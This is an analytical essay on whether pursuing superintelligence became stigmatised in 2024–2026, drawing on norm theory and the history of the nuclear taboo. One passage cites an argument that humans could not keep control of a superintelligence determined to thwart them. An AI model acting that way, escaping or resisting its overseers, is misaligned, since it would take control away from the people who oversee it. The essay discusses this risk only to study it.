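# Open pursuit of superintelligence, 2024–2026, and whether a stigma against it is emerging

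## What would it mean for the pursuit of superintelligence to carry a stigma?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Between 2024 and 2026, several companies named it as their goal, founders set up laboratories solely to pursue it, and the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI. Over the same period, pollsters found that large shares of the public favoured pausing or banning the work, and some of the people doing it asked for a slower pace. Opposition has made a few earlier technologies disreputable. Hardly any government today would boast of a chemical weapons programme, for example. Whether superintelligence is heading the same way depends partly on what counts as a stigma, because much of the evidence shows that people fear the technology,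 which does not always mean they disapprove of pursuing it.

### Superintelligence and AGI

Under the usual definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field that matters. Bostrom does not specify how anyone would build it or whether it would be conscious. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the best human chess player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Because the definition requires breadth, Deep Blue qualifies at most as what Bostrom calls a domain-specific superintelligence.

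Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal that companies usually named before superintelligence, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, a habit that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes, and those who distinguish them disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, set the threshold at the level of the median human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system that performed like a decent specialist in nearly every field would exceed the DeepMind threshold but not meet the stricter one.

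Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. On virtually any problem, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on that problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. They draw no sharp line between AGI and that level. They measure intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical average of an agent's performance over all computable tasks that gives simpler tasks more weight, and intelligence forms a continuum on that measure.

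The continuum between AGI and superintelligence makes a stigma harder to establish. People most easily disapprove of an act they can all recognise when it happens, and a company that advances in small steps may never perform one. The company can also say that it is only building AGI, and be right by its own definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some actors treat AGI as a waypoint. For them, seeking AGI is an earlier stage of the same project as seeking superintelligence.

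### Norm, stigma and taboo

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind, such as states or companies. People can support a norm that does not apply to them. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman gives the example of a businessman who expects monks to live ascetically but does not think he should do so himself. Similarly, a minister could admire restraint in private laboratories and feel no shame about funding a national programme.

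Goffman uses "stigma" for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", one that makes others turn away from a person they would otherwise have accepted, so breaking a rule is not enough to create one. He adds that no attribute is discrediting by itself, because its effect depends on who is looking and what they expect. A professional criminal he quotes used to glance over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case somebody he knew saw him, while a middle-class boy would walk in without a thought. Goffman was writing about individuals, and applying his idea to companies and states stretches it, but the mechanism carries over well enough. Being linked to something stigmatized lowers one's standing, so those with standing to lose avoid the link or hide it.

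Goffman describes some people who bear a stigma but are untouched by it, sure that everyone else is wrong. So a founder's willingness to announce on stage that he is building superintelligence doesn't show whether the pursuit is stigmatized. It may be that no one considers it shameful, or that he belongs to a circle that honours what outsiders condemn.

A taboo is stronger than a stigma. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) describes a taboo as a particularly forceful prohibition on behaviour that people regard as dangerous, typically something that one does not do, say or touch. People still consider a stigmatised act as an option, though it would harm their reputation, but they hardly discuss a taboo one, whatever its benefits.

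### Fear and disapproval

Fearing an activity is different from disapproving of the people who do it. Most people fear surgery but would be delighted if their daughter became a surgeon, because they are afraid of what may happen to them and do not think badly of surgeons. People can also disapprove of someone without being afraid of them, as they do with plagiarists.

Fear and stigma do reinforce each other. Goffman lists "dangerous" beside "bad" and "weak" among the traits that can taint a person. A surgeon who operated on people without their agreement would lose his licence and most of his friends, even if the operations went no worse than usual, because he had no right to impose the danger. Fear of superintelligence could turn into stigma in the same way if people came to believe that its builders had no right to impose its dangers. A poll in which respondents call the technology dangerous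 does not show whether they believe this.

Much of the case for prohibition appeals to fear. If Anyone Builds It, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, calls AI development "a race to suicide" and imagines the great powers stopping it out of self-preservation. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, asks the government to treat the development of superintelligence as a security threat and prohibit it. Neither argument depends on the people in the laboratories being disreputable. A forum comment under the title *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* objects to this restraint. It argues that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so campaigners who warn of extinction but decline to condemn the people responsible will seem not to believe their own warning. That is probably too strong, since people pay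 for flood defences without hating anyone, but the comment does show that someone can want a ban on superintelligence and still think well of the people trying to build it.

### The nuclear taboo as a model

Writers on AI most readily turn to the precedent of the nuclear taboo, the claimed international norm against first use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about non-use, from the record of non-use itself. Leaders have come to see first use as practically unthinkable, although American officials in the 1950s had expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. She gives much of the credit to a grassroots movement and to states without nuclear weapons, which worked against long resistance from the US government. The precedent is attractive because, if she is right, a technology can lose its respectability against the wishes of the strongest states,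 even when it is enormously valuable to them. An essay in the magazine Persuasion proposes prohibiting superintelligence under a "trust but verify" regime like the one for nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as the precedent for its opening article.

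The nuclear taboo is a weaker model than this use of it suggests. As Tannenwald acknowledges, realists in international relations see the taboo as little more than prudence, meaning that states hold back because they fear the consequences. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, also warns that the taboo may look stronger than it is because of survivorship bias, since the only crises we can study are those that ended without nuclear use.

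The nuclear taboo condemns first use of the weapons but not possession. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most states from acquiring them, but it lets five keep theirs pending disarmament, and those five openly prepare to use them. A stigma against superintelligence that closely followed this model would condemn using such a system against an enemy but let the leading countries go on building it.

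### What a stigma could attach to, and who could impose it

The draft treaty is more exact, in that its parties agree not to develop superintelligence, deploy it, or seek to do either. Each of these acts could carry a stigma on its own, as could the narrower offence of doing any of them without proper safeguards.

A stigma against pursuing superintelligence would apply to announcing the goal, raising money for it and hiring people to reach it. Disapproval has held back a technology at this early stage at least once. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts describes how climate scientists and activists effectively prevented even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming. The group estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that amount in cost.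 After the editor of a major climate journal broke the prohibition, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. AI Impacts doubts that the same method would work on AI, which already has a large literature and many people with careers invested in it.

Stigma is harder to use against building superintelligence, because outsiders have to be able to see the work. A nuclear power station is obvious early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

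Deploying a superintelligence is the closest parallel to using a nuclear weapon, but a stigma against deployment alone might come too late. Rendall and colleagues argue that humans could not keep control of a superintelligence determined to thwart them, and that the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent.

Medicine shows how a stigma against skipping safeguards works. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts guesses that if Pfizer had run one for covid in defiance of the US regulator, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived as a company. The stigma would have attached to defying the regulator, not to making vaccines. A similar stigma in AI would leave the pursuit of superintelligence respectable, and might even reward a company that could present itself as the careful one.

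A stigma also depends on its audience. *Bodies*, an online companion on the social treatment of bodily difference, argues that the ability to fix a stigma on someone depends on social, economic and political power. Voters are numerous but act mostly through elections. Investors can withhold capital, and colleagues can refuse to join a laboratory or to honour those who do. States can forbid the work, or fund and praise it. AI Impacts thinks that scientific communities have unusual leverage early in a technology's life because they are small, international and attentive to a few prestigious members, whereas most norms are local. Nuclear power, for example, is far more acceptable in France than in Italy. The same statement about superintelligence could lower a company's standing with voters and raise it with investors, so a claim that "a stigma exists" means little unless it specifies which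 act is stigmatised and by whom.

### Backlash or prestige

In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that AGI research was likely to become stigmatised. In his view, people treat harmful things as evil in order to limit them. Decades of films and novels have already primed the public against thinking machines, and ordinary AI products will provoke people further through lost jobs, sexual uses that disgust them, and violence at a distance. Once the backlash becomes moral, it can deprive AGI research of the people, money and services it needs. Talented researchers would leave quickly, because they are used to being admired and have no experience of being despised, and investors would follow. Disgust also spreads by association, so a small laboratory can taint the large corporation that owns it, and then the suppliers, landlords and banks that serve it. Laws would come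 last and pass easily, as he thinks they did against chemical weapons and human cloning. Miller concluded that such a backlash would make AGI much less likely by 2043. When readers pressed him, he was sure that moral condemnation is powerful but much less sure that anyone could organise it globally.

His target is AI research as a whole, so anger over jobs might discredit the entire industry without singling out superintelligence. A reply to him, *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*, raises a more serious problem. Opposition has slowed nuclear power and some genetic engineering, but few people look down on nuclear scientists or geneticists, so a technology can evidently be slowed without its developers being stigmatized. The reply also expresses doubt that any backlash could outweigh AI's short-term benefits, and the research by AI Impacts gives that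 doubt some support. In its cases, the gains from the forgone technology were often spread too widely for any single company to capture, whereas the gains from AI look easier to capture.

Dasdan (2025) describes the opposite position in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures. He models AI development as a game in which each player does better by accelerating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. He then compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, including reputational cost. Chemical and biological weapons face a powerful taboo, but he writes that leading AI development "confers prestige rather than stigma" and that restraint looks like weakness.

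If that is true, it removes the one force Miller counts on. Suppose, crudely, that a company gains *g* by racing ahead instead of holding back, and loses *s* in reputation. It races as long as *g* is larger than *s*. Miller expects *s* to grow until it exceeds *g* for enough engineers, investors and suppliers. Dasdan is in effect claiming that *s* is negative.

He offers very little evidence for it. He gives several citations for his sentence on chemical and biological weapons but none for the one on prestige. He rates the stigma against nuclear weapons as "high" in a table, but describes a mixture of stigma and prestige in the text. The paper is a preliminary draft by a single author, who says he wrote it with AI assistance. He does say that his framework would be refuted by a verifiable voluntary pause of twelve months or more with the major developers taking part. But such a pause would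 not settle the point about prestige, because companies might also stop out of fear.

Miller was forecasting and Dasdan was describing the present, so both could be right. Some people in high office admired nuclear weapons, for example, before a taboo against them developed.

### Three readings of the record

One reading of the years since 2024 is that a stigma against pursuing superintelligence is forming. If so, disapproval would be spreading from the public to people who can act on it. Recruits would be starting to decline jobs, funders to keep their names out of it, and officials to avoid appearing with those who pursue the goal. The reading is false if these reactions don't increase as alarm rises, or if the apparent disapproval turns out to be fear.

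Companies and governments may instead be pre-empting a stigma. In this case, disapproval has begun, but they keep it from becoming a norm, for instance by renaming the goal, reassuring the public or discrediting the critics. This explanation needs evidence both that the disapproval existed and that these actions affected it. It fails if the disapproval becomes a norm anyway.

The remaining interpretation is that no stigma is forming. In this view, people fear the work without thinking it shameful, or think it shameful but have no way to penalize those who do it. The pursuit continues to bring money and honour without any special effort to protect it. This interpretation would be refuted if pursuing superintelligence increasingly damaged the reputations of those doing it among investors, colleagues or states.

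The last two readings are the hardest to tell apart, because under both, companies pursue superintelligence openly and suffer no consequences. They differ in whether disapproval was growing beforehand and whether someone's actions stopped it. A change of name is also ambiguous, because a company might drop the word "superintelligence" if using it has started to hurt the company, which would be a sign that a stigma is forming.

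## How can an emerging international norm be detected?

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) points out that scholars can't observe norms directly and have to infer them from indirect evidence, as they do with interests and threats. The most useful evidence is how others react. Breaking a norm provokes disapproval or stigma, while following it earns praise, or no reaction once everyone takes the norm for granted.

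An emerging norm can also be detected when states justify breaking it. In the 1990s the United States repeatedly explained why it needed land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that it recognised an emerging norm against land mines, because otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. The mines stayed in place, so the norm would not have been visible from US actions alone. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore measure a norm separately from compliance with it, which makes it possible to ask whether the norm changes what states do.

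### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. If enough governments agree, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt the norm because they want to seem legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

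Finnemore and Sikkink place a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade, and say it is rarely reached before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, roughly a third of those that then existed, and all twenty had faced strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some without such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster, with the support of 60 states by May 1997 and, by their count, 124 signatories to the treaty that December. A third of today's 193 UN members would be about 64. But the threshold is a tentative generalisation from past cases, and they acknowledge that no theory explains why norms reach the tipping point when they do.

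It also matters which states agree. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support, so for land mines the critical states were those that made or used them, such as France and Britain. Other states are influential because of their moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The land mine norm spread even though the United States refused to join. An American refusal would be a bigger obstacle to a norm against superintelligence, because a single country that kept building could defeat the norm's purpose. Sixty-four states could meet the numerical threshold without affecting development if none of them had a leading AI laboratory.

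Many norms never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement failed even though it shared many of its campaigners with the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage. According to one explanation that Finnemore and Sikkink report, norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. Superintelligence only partly fits this pattern. Its opponents fear bodily harm on the largest possible scale, but the chain from a training run to anyone's death is long and disputed.

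Early outrage is a poor guide to which norms will succeed. According to the abstract of a talk at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, people condemned both submarines and poison gas as barbaric during the First World War. Afterwards, only the attempts to ban gas succeeded, and navies came to treat the submarine as an ordinary weapon. The speaker attributes the difference partly to wartime rhetoric and to sustained campaigning about gas after the war.

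The life cycle describes states, but companies do most of the work towards superintelligence. Finnemore and Sikkink focus on governments, with one exception, a campaign in which environmental activists lobbied McDonald's directly over its sandwich boxes. They also note that professions teach their members what to value, as medicine teaches doctors to value life. A norm against superintelligence could therefore take hold among engineers before any government adopted it, and counting the states that had adopted it would not reveal this.

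### How strong is a norm?

In *Which Norms Matter?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) treats the strength of a norm as a matter of degree and measures it in three ways. Specificity is how clearly the norm states what it forbids, durability is how long it has been in force and how well it has withstood challenges, and concordance is how widely states accept it in diplomacy and treaties.

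A norm against superintelligence would score poorly on specificity, because developers do not agree where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. It could hardly score at all on durability after only two years. But any new norm has had little time to last or to be written into treaties, so low scores do not show that no norm is forming. For a young norm, the change in its scores over time is better evidence than their current level.

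*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. A government disputes how the ban on torture applies when it calls its treatment of prisoners a permissible exception, and disputes the ban's validity when it says torture is acceptable. Claiming an exception may even strengthen the ban, because the government concedes that it needs one. The paper finds that disputes over application tended to strengthen the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should act to stop mass atrocities. Disputes over the whaling ban also began with its application but turned into attacks on its validity, which weakened it. The paper argues that a norm remains stable as long as compliance is fairly high and people still call violations violations.

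A company that insists it is not building superintelligence disputes only whether a norm against building it applies to its work, while a company that calls building superintelligence a duty to humanity rejects any such norm.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the pattern over a larger set of cases, provided that disputes over application do not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, challengers were pushed into attacking a norm's validity because they perceived international institutions as unfair, while in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered. Even a very powerful challenger may remain isolated. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) reports that the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread to the rest of the human rights regime, while African objections to the duty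 to prosecute international crimes did spread and came to threaten the wider system of international criminal justice.

These studies concern norms that states had already accepted, so they are less useful for telling whether a new one exists. Researchers also do not agree on a single measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, lists legal status, institutional backing, compliance, implementation and concordance among the measures in use, and notes that different choices of measure have often led to competing conclusions.

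### Six indicators for superintelligence

Six indicators, drawn from this research and from the meaning of stigma, can be checked against the record since 2024.

| Indicator | Reading that suggests a stigma | Reading that suggests none |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment of the goal | Companies seeking superintelligence deny it, or describe the work more vaguely after criticism | They announce the goal to investors, recruits and voters, and go on doing so after criticism |
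| Unprompted justification | Executives defend the pursuit before anyone has challenged it | They present it like any other product and defend it only when asked |
| Burden of proof | Boards, regulators and journalists expect developers to show that the pursuit is acceptable | They expect critics to show that it is not |
| Penalties for pursuers | Recruits, funders or colleagues stay away and give the goal as their reason | Announcing the goal attracts money, staff and honours |
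| Agreement among states | Governments condemn the pursuit by name and then prohibit it in law | They leave it out of their declarations, or praise it |
| Costly restraint | A company or state gives up revenue or a lead because it considers the pursuit wrong | It promises restraint but gives up nothing |

Concealment is hard to observe directly, so evidence of it would have to come from leaked documents, former employees or a company that told its investors one thing and the public another. Companies also hide their methods from competitors, so only hiding the goal of building superintelligence should count as evidence of a stigma.

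Justification is easier to find but can mislead. *Most humane of all weapons*, an article on the history of airpower, argues that American air officers between the world wars were already adopting precision bombing when they borrowed the language of discrimination, the principle that attackers should spare civilians, to justify it. This strengthened the norm but shifted its focus from how many civilians died to how carefully the bombers aimed. A company that defends superintelligence without being asked probably expects disapproval, which is evidence that some exists, but the company may still be doing what it would have done anyway.

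The burden of proof can shift without any stigma, as it has for drug companies, which must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. A licensing law for advanced AI would therefore be weak evidence of a stigma unless its supporters also regarded pursuing superintelligence as suspect in itself.

Penalties come closest to the meaning of stigma, because they show people losing standing, but the reason for them also matters. An investor may avoid a laboratory that seems overpriced, and an engineer may turn one down for a better offer, without either expressing disapproval.

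A declaration commits states to much less than a law does. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign that the norm has reached critical mass, since treaties usually specify how many states must ratify first. The text also has to concern superintelligence, because even a hundred governments could endorse "safe AI" without disapproving of attempts to build it.

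Restraint that means giving up something valuable is the most persuasive behavioural evidence of a norm, since few actors do this for show. But the motive may be prudence. *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?* (2018) makes different predictions about how long the taboo will last depending on whether it rests on moral or strategic logic. A similar test would work for AI. A company that stops because its system is dangerous can start again once its engineers think they have solved the problem, but better engineering should not be enough to change the mind of a company that stops because it thinks nobody has the right to build such a system.

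### A worked example

How far should one observation change our minds? Suppose an observer begins with no view about whether a stigma is forming, being pre-empted or failing to form, and gives each reading a probability of one third. The observer then estimates how likely a company seeking superintelligence would be to say so openly under each. *All the numbers in this example are invented.*

Let the probability of an open declaration be 0.6 if a stigma is forming, since many companies would not yet feel much pressure to hide. Let it be 0.8 if someone has pre-empted the stigma, and 0.9 if none is forming, with the remaining 0.1 covering companies that stay quiet for commercial reasons.

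Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the observation under that reading, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. After an open declaration, the probability that a stigma is forming is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.6 / 2.3 ≈ 0.26.

Concealment has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

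| Reading | At the start | After an open declaration | After concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stigma is forming | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| It is being pre-empted | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| It is failing to form | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

On these numbers, openness is only one and a half times as likely if no stigma is forming as if one is, so seeing it barely changes an observer's view. It also gives the observer almost no help in telling whether a stigma was pre-empted or failed to form. Concealment is four times as likely if a stigma is forming as if none is, so seeing it would change the observer's view considerably.

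If five companies declared superintelligence as their goal and each decided independently, the probability that a stigma is forming would fall to about 0.08. But companies copy one another and compete for the same investors, and the first to announce the goal makes it easier for the rest. Five declarations are therefore stronger evidence against a stigma than one, but much weaker evidence than five independent declarations would be.

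### Could the indicators fit any outcome?

Someone determined to find a stigma could probably find one in almost any record by reading openness as defiance and silence as shame, and someone determined not to find one could explain away the same facts. Requiring the three probabilities to add up to one partly limits this, because no observation can raise all three, but people can still choose the probabilities after seeing the evidence.

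Researchers can test each reading by deciding beforehand which indicators would count against it. The claim that a stigma is forming loses support if penalties and restraint that requires sacrifice stay flat while public alarm rises, even if speeches about danger become more common. The order of events matters for pre-emption, which loses support if a company adopted a reassuring name before it had suffered any negative consequences, or if those consequences kept getting worse afterwards. The claim that no stigma is forming loses support if recruits, investors or governments repeatedly give up something they value and name the pursuit itself as their reason. One resignation would not be enough, because a few occur in every industry.

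Two years of evidence cannot show that a stigma against pursuing superintelligence will never form. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, and two of those years would not have been enough to rule it out. But two years of evidence can show whether penalties for the pursuit, and restraint that requires a sacrifice, are increasing. Anyone who dismisses that evidence too, and asks for more time, is no longer making a claim about 2024 to 2026.

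## What does open talk of using nuclear weapons in the 1950s show about openness today?

In the worked example, a company's open declaration was only weak evidence against a stigma, because companies might speak openly while a stigma was still forming. Similarly, two American presidents told reporters between 1950 and 1955 that they might use atomic bombs, and the taboo on first use still developed. But declassified records show that officials were less open than their best-known remarks suggest, which affects how far they can be compared with today's AI companies.

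### What officials said, and to whom

President Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945, said in May 1950 that he would do it again if necessary (Otago Daily Times, *Truman Would Authorise Use Of Atomic Bomb Again If Necessary*, 1950). In July, a month into the Korean War, he told reporters that he was not considering using the bomb there (Greymouth Evening Star, *Truman And The Atom Bomb*, 1950). On 30 November, as Chinese troops were driving back the United Nations forces, he promised to take whatever steps the military situation required (Truman, *The President's News Conference*, 1950). When a reporter asked whether those included the atomic bomb, he said they included every weapon the country had. He added, "There has always been active consideration of its use," which seems to conflict with his answer in July. He also called it a terrible weapon and said he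 did not want to see it used.

The White House clarified the same day that having a weapon always implies considering its use, but that only the president could authorise using the bomb, and he had not done so. Truman's foreign policy advisers had suggested the clarification, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, and some diplomats worried that communist propagandists would exploit his remarks. Truman had spoken openly only because a reporter pressed him, and his staff spent the afternoon qualifying what he had said.

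Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted atomic weapons to be treated like any others. At a National Security Council meeting on 11 February, Eisenhower suggested considering small atomic weapons against Kaesong, an area in Korea where the armistice talks had given communist troops immunity from attack. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to "break down this false distinction", according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. At the end, Eisenhower ruled out discussing weapons with the allies.

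In early March, Dulles told Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that it was wrong to attach "the stigma of immorality to any particular weapon", according to the National Security Archive's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953). Dulles thought the immoral act was starting an aggressive war, whatever weapons were used. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 31 March he and Eisenhower agreed they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, though Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time.

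These private remarks are better evidence of a stigma than a peace campaigner's speech would be, because Dulles wanted the stigma gone and had no reason to exaggerate it to colleagues who might have welcomed a bolder policy. He was, however, describing other people's feelings, not his own.

The period's most explicit statement on using nuclear weapons was secret. On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a paper on basic security policy in which the National Security Council (1953) decided that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The Council also barred anyone from making this policy public without its further consideration. Officials disagreed about what they had decided. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, explained that the State Department took the sentence on munitions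 as permission to plan. On that reading, the president would still have to consider in any limited war whether using the weapons would widen the fighting, drive away allies or make an enemy more likely to use its own.

NSC 162/2 was secret, so it does not belong in a list of open statements, although it contains the boldest wording. Its secrecy even points towards a stigma, but only weakly, since governments keep most war plans secret. The Council also wanted free nations to understand and approve the policy "as and when feasible", so it evidently expected some of them to object.

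Officials spoke openly again in March 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast. On March 15 Dulles indicated to reporters that the United States would probably use small tactical atomic weapons in a general war in the Far East, according to *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a repost of a Politico article. Eisenhower supported him the next day. A week later a reporter reminded Eisenhower that he had said he saw no reason not to use such weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Eisenhower did not dispute the wording (*The President's News Conference*, 1955). He said that if a weapon could be limited to military use, he knew of no reason to use a large explosion less freely than a small one. In the same answer he called atomic war "too horrible for man to endure and to practice".

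The bullet remark was therefore narrower than it sounds out of context. Eisenhower claimed that whether an attack is acceptable depends on its target rather than the type of weapon, and he excluded police actions and the indiscriminate bombing of cities. But he made the claim in public and defended it when he had a chance to withdraw it.

In April Senator Mike Mansfield attacked the "dangerous new doctrine" of limited atomic war and warned that it might lead to national suicide (*Use of Atom Weapons*, Papers Past). A week later James Reston, the chief Washington correspondent of the New York Times, wrote that the idea that small atomic weapons were conventional was gaining ground among officials every day (*Atomic War*, Papers Past). Reston's readers that spring could reasonably have concluded that Dulles was winning the argument.

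### How the taboo grew against American wishes

Dulles failed to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald tries to explain why in a 2005 article on where the taboo came from. She attributes it to a combination of public pressure, attempts by rival powers to discredit each other's weapons, the scruples of individual leaders, and the habit of not using the bomb. Her 1999 article examined whether the taboo had held the United States back in four cases.

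Tannenwald begins in 1945, when there was little stigma against the atomic bomb. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. People could compare the new weapon to the bombing of cities, which the US Air Force expected to continue with better bombs, or to poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second. After reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, tried to play down the evidence. She thinks they were afraid that people would class the bomb with gas.

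American officials nevertheless helped to set the bomb apart. In 1946 Truman gave control of it to a civilian commission and refused to give the military custody. That January the first resolution of the UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, an American official, had drafted the phrase, and later wrote that he had mainly meant biological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission turned the phrase into a formal category that included atomic bombs and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The UN had been making the distinction for more than four years by the time Dulles complained that it was false.

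In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council organised the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban the bomb. Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed it, but the figure is a poor measure of free opinion because many signatories lived under governments that expected them to sign. She treats the petition partly as Soviet strategy. The Soviet Union repeatedly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons while it built its own, because a ban would have deprived the United States of an advantage. She argues that the proposals worked anyway because they appealed to people with no stake in Soviet policy.

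The US government opposed a ban on use, but it did not want to look like an opponent of disarmament. Tannenwald calls this rhetorical entrapment. In her account, both superpowers joined disarmament talks to appear moral, however cynically, and so kept the case against nuclear weapons on the agenda. Two records from inside the administration support her. After his December 1953 UN speech on the peaceful use of atomic energy, Eisenhower conceded to his advisers that announcing an intention to use atomic weapons would clash with the speech, and said that he did not want to disappoint the small nations it had encouraged, according to minutes from the Office of the Historian. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, February 9, 1955* (1955) shows that Dulles told colleagues, five weeks before the bullet remark, that the government could not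 risk seeming opposed to disarmament.

Fallout gave the movement a more tangible grievance. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test, and radioactive debris fell on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke to the press on 31 March to calm the public, but he said that one sufficiently large hydrogen bomb could destroy the New York metropolitan area, according to WordDisk's *President Eisenhower and AEC Chairman Strauss face questioners at a press conference* (1954). A week later Eisenhower (1954), in a news conference reposted as *Domino Theory Principle*, told reporters that he had no intention of finding out how big such bombs could be. Bravo had harmed people who were not enemies in a war, and their injuries gave others far from any battlefield a reason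 to object to the weapons.

Non-nuclear states kept up the pressure through the UN General Assembly, which repeatedly called for a ban on using nuclear weapons, while the United States and its NATO allies voted against it. As years passed without nuclear use, non-use became a custom that a leader would have to break. Supporters of smaller weapons, and later of a supposedly "clean" bomb, kept challenging the line between nuclear and conventional arms. Tannenwald thinks the taboo began to prevail only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so it was still tentative when Eisenhower compared using nuclear weapons to using a bullet.

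### Was it deterrence instead?

Realists, who attribute non-use to prudence, can point to a lack of good targets as well as fear of retaliation. The records from 1953 give them some support. In the same discussion where he called for an end to the "tabu", Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets. He also said an atomic attack would upset the allies because they felt they would be the battleground in a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The world opinion that constrained Dulles was therefore based at least partly on fear.

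Rationalists, who explain norms by their usefulness to those who keep them, add that a total ban on using nuclear weapons is easier to agree on than any limit on their size or targets. Once one side has used a small bomb, it is hard to find another clear place to stop. On this view, the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is a convention that suits everyone and can last without moral revulsion.

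Tannenwald replies that the superpowers reached a strategic stalemate only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. She also argues that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not obvious in advance, since US officials spent years trying to erase it. Later evidence counts against the claim that the weapons were useless. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, military and political leaders during that war thought tactical nuclear weapons would be useful, and even necessary if the war expanded, but they did not use them.

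In *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo*, first published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burr and Kimball (2015) argue that the taboo exists. They describe how warnings that allies would condemn the use of nuclear weapons discouraged Lyndon Johnson's White House from seriously considering them in Vietnam. But they count political and bureaucratic constraints as part of the taboo, along with moral ones. That makes the taboo much easier to find, because a president who only wanted to keep his allies would count as observing it.

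We cannot test how much world opinion and a lack of good targets each contributed to the United States not using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, the economist calls it speculative whether the United States would have used them had the war gone on for many more months. Deterrence and the taboo probably both mattered, but they were so often reasons for the same behaviour that non-use alone cannot separate their effects.

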